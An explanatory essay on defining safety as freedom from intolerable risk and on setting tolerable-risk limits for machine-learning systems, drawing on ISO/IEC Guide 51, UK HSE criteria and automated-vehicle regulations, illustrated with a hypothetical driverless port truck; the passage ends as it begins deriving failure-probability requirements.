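# Safety as freedom from intolerable risk: defining it and demonstrating it for engineering systems that use machine learning

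## What "freedom from intolerable risk" means

In engineering, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This definition comes from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide gives people who write technical standards a common vocabulary for products ranging from toys to power plants. A product that meets the definition can still hurt someone, but its makers have to show that the risk is low enough. Engineers have long done this by analysing designs that people wrote down in full. Many newer systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting data and not from a programmer's rules, which makes it much harder to show that the risk is low enough.

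A hypothetical driverless yard truck carries containers around a port, on ground where dock workers also walk. It relies on a machine-learning component to recognise people in its camera images. Any figures for the truck are illustrative.

### The vocabulary of Guide 51

The ISO/IEC definition of safety relies on the definitions of harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving mass of the truck. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the port, a worker on the truck's route is exposed to the hazard. The hazardous event is the truck failing to brake, and the worker may avoid harm by hearing the engine and jumping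 clear.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's makers have taken protective measures, such as a speed limit or a fence. Tolerable risk is the level of risk accepted in a given context under society's current values; ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. Safety is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

The engineering definition therefore includes a social judgement. ISO/IEC expect the tolerable level of risk to depend on what a product has to do, on cost and on what is achievable. They also want people to review that level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a truck that counts as safe today could stop counting as safe in ten years even if the truck hasn't changed.

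ISO/IEC also warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which is a misunderstanding. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because the word "safety" adds no information and buyers may take it as a promise of no risk. In the same passage they describe being safe as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which is looser than the formal definition. Suppose the truck's camera system fails to detect workers in one kind of reflective jacket, and nobody has noticed. Under the formal definition the truck is unsafe if the resulting risk is intolerable, but under the looser description it could still count as safe because the hazard is unrecognised. Learned components can fail in ways that no one has thought to list, so the formal definition is the better one to use for them.

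### How the wording changed

The guide has gone through three editions.

| Edition | Safety | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | Physical injury, or damage to health or property |
| 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | Physical injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment |
| 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment |

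The original wording, in ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), came from a 1986 guide on general terms. Its introduction made a still useful distinction between evaluating risk and judging safety. Evaluating risk means estimating how probable and how severe a harm is, which is "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety means deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and that depends on the society concerned. Testing can inform this judgement but cannot settle it.

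ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) introduced definitions of tolerable and residual risk, but its wording was slightly inconsistent. It defined safety as freedom from "unacceptable" risk, yet a few paragraphs later it described achieving safety as reducing risk to a "tolerable" level. The 2014 edition used "tolerable" in both places and declared the two words synonymous, which did not change how strict the requirement was. Changes to the definition of harm probably matter more in practice, because the 1999 edition added harm to the environment and the definition no longer requires an injury to be physical.

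The 2014 edition is still current; ISO/IEC confirmed it on 6 November 2019 and again on 14 July 2025. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for workplaces that people share with autonomous machines. IEC gives machine learning as one of its reasons for writing the newer guide, which keeps tolerable risk as the goal and the 2014 guide as a binding reference.

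There is much less agreement outside the standards committees. For *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put the title question to 518 people in North American industry, about half of them safety professionals, and found no shared definition in the answers. Because respondents volunteered, the survey cannot show how common each view is, but it is good evidence that people in the same trade mean different things by "safety". The paper's table of existing definitions also mistakenly attributes the 1999 wording to the 2014 guide.

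### Absolute and relative safety

Safety can be defined absolutely, as the absence of any risk, or relatively, as risk no higher than a certain level. ISO/IEC have always taken the relative view. The sentence "There can be no absolute safety" appears in both the 1990 and 1999 editions, and according to the 2014 text, some risk is inherent in every product.

Lawmakers have been less consistent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules under which the United Nations, the European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom approve automated vehicles. The UN and EU regulations require freedom from "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk greater than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to that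 of careful and competent human drivers. These requirements are relative to human driving, and none of the texts defines safety or risk outright.

The German ordinance contains three different standards: no danger, no more danger than usual, and less danger than usual. One paragraph prohibits, without qualification, any operation of an autonomous vehicle that endangers life and limb. Another requires the authority to revoke a permit once it appears that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule out every hazard in open traffic, so a literal reading would ban the vehicles the ordinance exists to permit. Elsewhere the ordinance forbids only significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for test cases that show an improvement on human drivers.

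Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers face legal uncertainty that may take court cases to resolve. They rely only on the wording of the law, and a court might well interpret the strict paragraphs leniently. They point to one clause of the German road traffic act that could give developers some leeway, but they are not sure the law permits that reading. The practical concern is still valid, because more cautious driving lowers risk but also reduces mobility, and an engineer cannot balance the two under a rule that allows no risk.

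Evidence on how ordinary people use the word "safe" goes partly against the standards bodies' warning. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that everyday language often has "safe" in comparative form, as in "safer than", which fits poorly with an all-or-nothing meaning. It also found that numerical meanings of risk are rare in everyday speech. The port's workers may therefore understand a claim that a truck is "safe" as a comparison with the human driver it replaced, whatever probability the engineers had in mind.

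### From risk to scenarios

Nobody can observe a risk directly, so engineers need to put the ISO definition in more concrete terms before they can test a system against it. Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen (2018) do this in *AI + Safety*, a position paper from DNV, a company that assesses and certifies ships, energy installations and other industrial systems. They infer from the ISO definition that a system is safe if scenarios with intolerable consequences have a sufficiently low probability, or frequency, of occurring. A scenario is a sequence of conditions and events the system may meet, together with its outcome. In one scenario for the yard truck, a worker steps out from behind a stack of containers at dusk in the rain, the truck brakes too late and the worker dies.

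Call the set of all scenarios with intolerable outcomes $I$. The requirement then reads

$$P(I) \le p_{\max}$$

where $P(I)$ is the probability that any of them occurs during a stated period of operation, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that society will tolerate. Engineers now have something to list and a number to compare it with. They can ask what leads to a late stop, how often each of those conditions arises, and which change to the truck would make the whole sequence rarer.

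The translation is not quite equivalent to the original. ISO/IEC apply "tolerable" to risk, which combines probability and severity, while Agrell and colleagues apply it to the consequence and consider probability afterwards. If a truck bruised somebody every week, for example, a port could reasonably find the weekly bruising intolerable even though no single bruise may be an intolerable consequence. Setting a separate limit for each class of severity, including minor injuries, solves this problem.

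The limit has to apply to the whole set of scenarios, because otherwise a maker could meet it by dividing scenarios into smaller ones. For example, a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a yearly probability of one in a million, together have a yearly probability of one in a thousand.

The hardest question the translation leaves open is which scenarios belong in the set. Agrell and colleagues picture two overlapping regions, one containing every scenario the system can enter during its life, the other every scenario that leads to failure. They accept a scenario in the overlap, where the danger lies, only if its probability is sufficiently low or its consequence acceptable, and they note that the overlap may contain scenarios nobody has identified or assessed. Part of the overlap may also lie outside the conditions the designers planned for, since real use can go beyond them.

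Their example of a missed scenario is the 1997 Mercedes-Benz A-class, and it involves no machine learning. The Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld put the new car through a sudden evasive manoeuvre, the "moose test", and it rolled over at a fairly low speed. Mercedes recalled the cars already sold, stopped sales for three months, redesigned the chassis and suspension and added electronic stabilisation. The delay cost about 300 million Deutschmarks, which added some 12 per cent to the original development cost. An experienced manufacturer had missed this combination of speed and steering, even though the physics was not new and engineers had designed and understood every part of the car.

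The translation also doesn't specify how low a probability must be to count as "sufficiently low." Agrell and colleagues relate it to the gain from operating the system, which gives a reason for accepting a risk but doesn't set a numerical limit. They doubt that data alone can show that the probability is low enough, because severe events are rare and leave few records, so they propose combining data with models of the underlying physics.

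### What a learned component is

A programmer could try to write rules for finding a person in a camera image: look for an upright shape, of a certain height, with a head on top. Such rules fail on a worker who crouches, carries a ladder or stands half behind a wheel. Developers therefore collect examples. Each one pairs an input $x$, here an image, with the correct answer $y$, here "person" or "no person". They choose a large family of mathematical functions, commonly a neural network, which contains a great many adjustable numbers. They also choose a loss function $L$, which scores how far the output of a function $h$ lies from the correct answer. Training is the search for the function with the lowest average loss over the $m$ examples:

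$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Specialists call this average the "empirical risk". The name can be confusing because the average measures prediction errors, not harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that the usual loss is an abstract distance between the predicted and the true value. Unless the developers decide otherwise, the loss for missing a worker can be no greater than the loss for mistaking a shadow for one.

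A low average error on the examples is weak evidence of how the system will perform on images unlike them. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that where there are no training data, the output depends entirely on the family of functions the developers chose. A person who wrote a rule could explain its purpose, but a learned component usually comes with no such explanation, so people have to study its behaviour from outside.

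Developers can freeze the component by stopping the training before release and fixing the adjustable numbers for good. Every truck with that version then computes the same function next year as it does today, so today's test results still apply to that function. A self-learning system keeps adjusting its numbers after release as it receives new data. The function it computes in June may differ from the one its makers tested in January, and two trucks that started out identical may come to compute different functions. Learning after release can correct faults, but as Agrell and colleagues remark, if the new data come from a critical situation, the correction may come too late for that particular system.

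Even a frozen component has no single failure rate, because its performance depends on where and how people use it. Engineers use two concepts to describe this. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as a particular port, a range of speeds, no snow, and only trained staff on foot. In road transport it is usually called the "operational design domain". The domain does not specify how common each situation inside it is. Engineers describe that with the operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the situations that occur in real use.

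A calculation with made-up figures shows why both are necessary. Suppose a detector overlooks one person in 1,000 when it rains and one in 100,000 when it is dry, and that its operating domain includes both kinds of weather. If a tenth of all encounters with people happen in rain, it overlooks

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}200}$$

of the people it meets. If half the encounters happen in rain, the figure is about one in 2,000. The detector is the same and so is the domain, but the failure rate is almost five times as high. A maker who tests in a dry port and sells to a wet one has measured the wrong thing without breaking any stated limit. Freezing the component offers no protection against this, because the weather and the habits of the workers can change around it.

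### Risk and missing knowledge

Some philosophers of engineering think that the ISO definition leaves out uncertainty. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of uncertainty when they are not. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) argues that nearly all engineering decisions are like choosing between two dinner parties, where the probabilities are unknown, rather than betting at roulette, where they are known. Even a well-founded failure rate may not hold in the setting where the engineer applies it, and new kinds of failure may have no meaningful rate. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, or knowledge uncertainty.

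Hansson argues from existing engineering practice. Engineers build a bridge to carry twice the expected load partly because the theory behind the load calculation could be wrong, a possibility that is hard to correct for in any calculation. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) extended the survey to 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and found that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. Möller concludes in the thesis *Safety and decision-making* that an adequate concept of safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

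*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied this definition to learned components, defining safety as the reduction or minimisation of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Varshney and Alemzadeh then used it to identify three problems that ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, does not address. The training examples may come from different conditions than those of real use, and the developers may have no way of knowing it. Rare situations may be missing from the examples. The mathematical justification for training on averages relies on large numbers of cases, but a system in service meets a finite number and may do far worse on those than its average suggests.

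Hansson grants that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge and not a practical one. Inspecting a bridge, for example, does not make it stronger. But engineers must choose between designs, and he argues that a design with less uncertainty keeps the possible risk within narrower bounds.

A small example can test whether the ISO definition has room for this. A factory press needs a sensor that stops it when a hand comes near. Call each such occasion a demand, and suppose that the tolerable limit is one failure in 1,000 demands. Sensor A has a long record, and its failure probability per demand is very close to one in 10,000. Sensor B is new. Its engineers are 99 per cent sure that it practically never fails, and they allow a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would make it fail once in 100 demands. The average for B is

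$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

which is the same as for A. If risk means the average, both sensors are safe by the ISO definition, and equally so. For the very next demand that is correct, since the hand is in equal danger with either sensor. But there is a 1 per cent chance that B exceeds the tolerable limit tenfold, and if it does, every press with that sensor exceeds it at once. The same holds for a learned component that a maker copies into a whole fleet.

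The ISO definition can handle sensor B. ISO/IEC call risk a "combination" of probability and severity without requiring an average, and they leave the tolerable level to society. A regulator may therefore demand 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. Only sensor A meets this criterion until more testing reduces the doubt about sensor B's hidden fault. The tolerability criterion then includes knowledge uncertainty, and the two definitions lead to the same conclusion.

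This works only because somebody could assign a probability to the hidden fault. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person can always do so, in which case the ISO definition needs no supplement. Varshney and Alemzadeh, like Hansson, disagree. Hansson gives the example of a ship that a convincing analysis shows to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are likely to save. He thinks the naval engineer should fit them anyway because the analysis may be wrong, just as people were wrong to believe the Titanic was unsinkable. The ISO definition allows the lifeboats but gives no reason to install them once the calculated risk counts as tolerable. A tolerability criterion based only on calculated probability therefore leaves a serious gap for learned components, whose makers often cannot predict how they will behave in unfamiliar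 conditions.

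## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Guide 51 gives no figure for tolerable risk and leaves society to decide the level. In *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51*, a talk for radiation protection specialists, Billarand (2021) adds that the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable has no single value. Regulators and industries have therefore set limits in their own ways. Some count deaths per person, others deaths per hour of operation or per accident, and the resulting limits for the same machine can differ by a factor of a thousand.

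### The British scheme of three regions

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, has one of the most fully developed schemes. The scheme began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, and HSE later said this use of "tolerable" was new. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies the idea to work hazards in general.

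HSE distinguishes three criteria that regulators use, and finds each inadequate on its own. An equity-based criterion gives everybody a right to some level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk for any one person, but it tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents, but sets no upper limit on risk. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, so if applied strictly it would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

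The scheme combines the three. It caps the risk to any individual, requires operators to weigh costs against benefits below the cap, and expects good practice everywhere. HSE gives these guideline figures for the yearly risk of death:

| Region | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
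| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though operators must still take reasonably practicable measures |

The public limit is for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as those living near a power station.

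"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that an operator must take a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second sensor costs a port £4,000 over its lifetime and lowers the chance of a death in that time by 1 in 1,000. If the port values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £2,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor. Under ALARP the port should probably buy it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. ALARP sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so two careful assessors can disagree about the sensor.

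The upper limits are lenient. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, far below the worker limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. According to the consultancy Risktec, the worker limit roughly matched the risk to high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, so it looks generous for an oil or gas plant. A port that treated 1 in 1,000 as its target would accept a risk to its workers about twenty times that of a construction worker.

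HSE applies the limits to a hypothetical person, often the one most exposed to the hazard, and assumes a fixed pattern of exposure. Otherwise an employer could meet the limits by replacing its staff every few months, which would reduce each person's exposure without making the machine any safer.

A risk can be unacceptable even when its average across the population is low. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

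HSE is stricter about new building near existing hazards. It advises against most housing developments near major chemical plants where the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering a site already in use. The framework remains current. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

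### At least as safe as before

French railway engineers avoid setting an absolute limit on risk by requiring a new transport system to be at least as safe as comparable existing systems. This rule is called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Because it applies to the system overall, designers may accept more risk in one part, such as the doors, if they remove at least as much elsewhere, such as at the signals.

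The rule works well when there is a long record to compare with, as for metros and main-line trains. A single port has a short record. Suppose that 300 people work on foot at a port and that human-driven trucks have killed one of them in ten years. That is one death in 3,000 worker-years, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for a worker's yearly risk of death runs from about 1 in 120,000 to about 1 in 540. Records from many ports would narrow the range if the ports were similar enough.

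A precedent is also weak evidence that the old risk was tolerable. If the old trucks were dangerous because the port had saved money on lighting, the French rule would allow the new trucks to be equally dangerous. A regulator can correct this by choosing the best existing system as the reference, but that again requires judging what society should accept.

### Natural mortality as a yardstick

A German approach, which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes alongside the French and British ones, takes its reference from biology. Its name is "minimum endogenous mortality", where endogenous means from internal causes such as disease. In rich countries this mortality is lowest among children of about 5 to 15, and the standard puts it at 2 deaths per 10,000 children per year. A new technical system should not add noticeably to that figure. The method assumes that a person uses or meets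 about twenty technical systems and gives each a twentieth:

$$\frac{2}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The limit is a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death for each person from any one system. It protects every individual equally, and it does not depend on an accident record, so it is useful for machines with no predecessor.

Both of the rule's inputs are open to challenge. Nobody has counted the twenty systems, and a dock worker among cranes, forklifts and trucks may meet more dangerous machines than an office worker does. Child mortality in rich countries has fallen since engineers adopted the figure, so a fresh calculation would give a stricter limit. More fundamentally, a low natural death rate is not a reason to tolerate additional deaths. The rule also ignores a system's benefits and the cost of making it safer.

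### Limits for accidents with many deaths

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish a hundred separate deaths from one explosion that kills a hundred people. Regulators of chemical plants and transport deal with this by plotting the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people against $N$. They then draw a line that the plot must stay below:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

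The constant $C$ sets the overall strictness, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger.

HSE gives one point on such a line. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The rest of the line depends on the exponent $a$. The limit for 500 or more deaths would be 1 in 50,000 per year with $a = 1$, and 1 in 500,000 per year with $a = 2$, which expresses a special aversion to disasters.

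HSE based its figure on a political decision about industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks from the plants, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other risks, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The method also counts deaths per event, so if a software fault in a truck fleet killed ten people in ten ports on ten different days, the plot would show ten small accidents, despite their common cause. This is a serious weakness for learned components, because makers copy them into every vehicle.

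Aviation regulators set limits for individual failures. In the certification of large airliners, any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Historical records suggested roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth due to failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

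$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The figure of one hundred failure conditions was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with a thousand could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the intended total tenfold. The limit of 1 in a billion flight hours also applies only to catastrophic failures. For a failure that could kill a few people on board without destroying the aircraft, the limit is about 1 in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times looser.

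### The human driver as a benchmark

Regulators of automated vehicles mostly use a version of the French idea: the vehicle must be at least as safe as a human driver. Much depends on which driver they mean. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then

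$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

times the careful drivers' rate, so a vehicle that only matched the average would crash almost twice as often as a careful person.

The new United Nations rules consist of a global technical regulation and a separate UN regulation, No. 185, both of which cover fully driverless vehicles. They require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", and manufacturers must show this with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules set no single pass mark. According to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), vehicles cannot rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time.

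Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect in early 2027 if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

European Union rules come closest to providing a number for tolerable risk. The European Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion in a footnote to its 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, acknowledges a flaw in the figure in its guidance. Under the rules, manufacturers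 should consider competently and carefully driven vehicles where data exist, but the figure is based on overall accident data, which include careless drivers. The JRC suggests that it may be good practice to make the criteria more demanding over time.

The EU rules also specify what a vehicle must do in particular situations. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is stricter about cars that park themselves. They may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path, including people who cut in or cross. In return, the Commission lifted the cap of 1,500 new registrations per vehicle type per year for these cars, while keeping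 it for other driverless vehicles.

The British government proposes a safety standard with no numerical limit on risk. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act and bases the standard on "careful and competent" human drivers, which the department considers a higher standard than the average driver's. Earlier, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents all wanted vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

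The department gives practical reasons for rejecting a numerical target. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble collecting data. Crash statistics also become available only after vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them. Officials would therefore assess how vehicles behave, including how well they anticipate hazards and interact with other road users. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026 and the final principles were due to go to Parliament in 2027.

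Judging behaviour makes the standard testable, as in human driving tests. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But the department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, collectively, be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is weaker for a learned component than for a person. An examiner who watches someone drive well for an hour can reasonably expect them to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but can't expect the same of a machine after watching it for an hour. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

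### Objections to one overall number

People often shorten the human benchmark to the claim that automated vehicles will cause less harm overall than human drivers, which the industry calls a "positive risk balance". Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this is not enough. Many of their examples come from robotaxis in San Francisco.

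Their simplest objection is that a lower total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on the roads, 200 of them pedestrians. With the automated vehicles, 500 die, 400 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 800 to 100, but 200 more pedestrians die each year, even though pedestrians may never ride in the vehicles.

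Koopman and Widen also give a real but less conclusive example. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and 11 of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district has an exceptionally high number of emergency calls, so fire crews would meet more robotaxis there even if the vehicles behaved the same everywhere. The count shows where the burden fell, but we would need figures for calls and robotaxi traffic to tell whether the vehicles were more dangerous there.

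Judging a system only by its average safety can also excuse conduct that would be negligent in a person. One driving automation system was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a safety recall. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that such rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and so produced a net gain in safety. People would still object to a machine designed to break traffic law, and if it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, its maker could face a claim for negligent driving. American regulators already order recalls over particular defects or patterns of crashes, and have not historically asked whether the vehicle improves safety on balance.

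An average can also hide a catastrophe, because one death a year has the same yearly average as one accident a century that kills a hundred people. Koopman and Widen want the definition of risk to cover linked losses, and accept that a severe enough consequence may matter more than its probability. They describe robotaxis that blocked a street after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and ask what would happen in an earthquake. A whole fleet stopping at once could delay ambulances across a city, even if the vehicles themselves hurt nobody.

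They solve this by defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One is normally that the overall risk is low enough. Others may limit the risk that a particular group faces, require vehicles to obey traffic law, or require them to pull out of the way of a fire engine regardless of the collision risk their software calculates.

A defender of numerical limits can accept much of this and still keep the numbers, by using more of them. Let $R_{g,s}$ be the yearly risk that a system imposes on group $g$ of harm with severity $s$, and let $T_{g,s}$ be the tolerable level. The requirement becomes

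$$R_{g,s} \le T_{g,s} \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and } s$$

A limit for pedestrians would rule out the vehicles that double their deaths, and a limit for accidents with many victims would deal with the catastrophe. Existing practice already does this partly. HSE caps the risk to individuals whatever the benefit to others, and under the British draft principles vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, required operators to count any risk that a safety measure adds for other people against its benefit. For example, replacing a large tank with drums makes a plant's neighbours safer but adds risk for the workers who change the drums.

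In the invented example, separate limits would prevent 500 lives a year from being saved in order to protect 200 pedestrians. That will seem perverse to people who care only about the total, but obviously right to those who think each person has a right not to bear extra risk for others' benefit. The British draft compromises by using the word "disproportionate", which allows a small increase in risk. Separate limits are also difficult to apply in practice, because a regulator can divide road users by age, disability or district almost without end, and smaller groups have fewer accidents from which to estimate their risk.

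Nolte and colleagues, whose comparison of national rules appears in the previous section, raise a different objection to Koopman and Widen's proposal. They say that established definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm, so safety engineers can widen "harm" to include breaches of the law or lost mobility without rewriting the rest. They also find that the proposal's broader term, "loss", mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. Koopman and Widen anticipated the suggestion that existing terms could be reinterpreted. They argue that companies that treat a standard as a compliance exercise will choose the cheapest reading, so the standard's meaning has to be explicit.

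Koopman and Widen have the better argument here, at least for negligence. Engineers can assign a probability to a rolling stop, but a sensible limit on that probability would not express what is wrong with a company deciding to break the law. An explicit rule expresses this more clearly. Separate numerical limits are adequate for shifted risk and rare catastrophes, provided the regulator has chosen in advance which groups and severities the limits cover.

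### The limit for the yard truck

In the port example, the most exposed worker's risk of being killed by the driverless truck may be at most 1 in 100,000 per year. That worker might be someone who fastens containers on foot for a full working year. The limit is a hundred times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers and about a fifth of the total risk that a British construction worker faced in 1999/2000. It seems reasonable for a new machine whose designers can still change it cheaply. Because the limit is within HSE's tolerable region, a British port would also have to keep reducing the risk below it wherever reasonably practicable.

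Other methods would have given different results. The comparisons below assume a working year of 2,000 hours where a method counts hours.

| Method | Yearly limit for the truck | Compared with 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times looser, before the ALARP duty |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 10 times stricter |
| French rule, if human-driven trucks carried a risk of 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 times looser |
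| German rule | 1 in 100,000 | The same |
| EU indicative figure, if one worker bears all the risk | 1 in 5,000 | 20 times looser |
| Aviation limit for a failure that kills a few people | 1 in 5,000 for each failure condition | At least 20 times looser |

The EU figure limits deaths per hour of truck operation, so a truck can meet it even if one worker bears all the risk. At one death per 10 million hours, the limit allows one truck to cause 0.0002 deaths in its 2,000 hours. Shared equally among twenty workers, that is a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 each. If one of the twenty does all the work near the truck, that person's risk is 1 in 5,000. The aviation row assumes a similar worst case, in which every such failure kills the same worker.

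A curve for accidents with many deaths would hardly constrain the truck, because an accident with it would usually kill one person at most. The curve would matter if the truck carried explosives or crossed the staff bus route. The port would also need separate limits for serious injuries and for visitors, such as lorry drivers who step out of their cabs.

If a worker stepped out from behind a stack of containers, the EU's general rule for a hidden pedestrian would require the truck to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. The EU's rule for self-parking cars would require the truck not to hit the worker at all, so in practice it would have to pass every stack slowly enough to stop in time.

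## Turning tolerable risk into a probability requirement

The port sets a limit on a worker's yearly risk of death, but nobody can test a camera against that limit. The truck's builders need a figure for the truck's own behaviour, such as how often it may fail to brake when somebody is in its way. They get this figure by working backwards from the limit through the chain of events that would end in a death.

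### Working backwards from the limit

Engineers start by listing the hazardous scenarios. For each scenario $s$ they write down four quantities:

- $n_s$, the number of times a year the person at risk meets the scenario
- $f_s$, the system's failure probability per demand in that scenario
- $a_s$, the probability that the person cannot avoid the harm once the system has failed
- $d_s$, the probability that the harm is of the severity in question, here death

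The product of the four is the scenario's contribution to the yearly risk. All the contributions together must not exceed the tolerable level $T$:

$$\sum_s n_s \, f_s \, a_s \, d_s \le T$$

The sum is strictly an expected number of deaths, but for risks this small that is practically the same as a probability. Engineers can estimate $n_s$, $a_s$ and $d_s$ from traffic counts, accident statistics and crash physics, and then solve for $f_s$.

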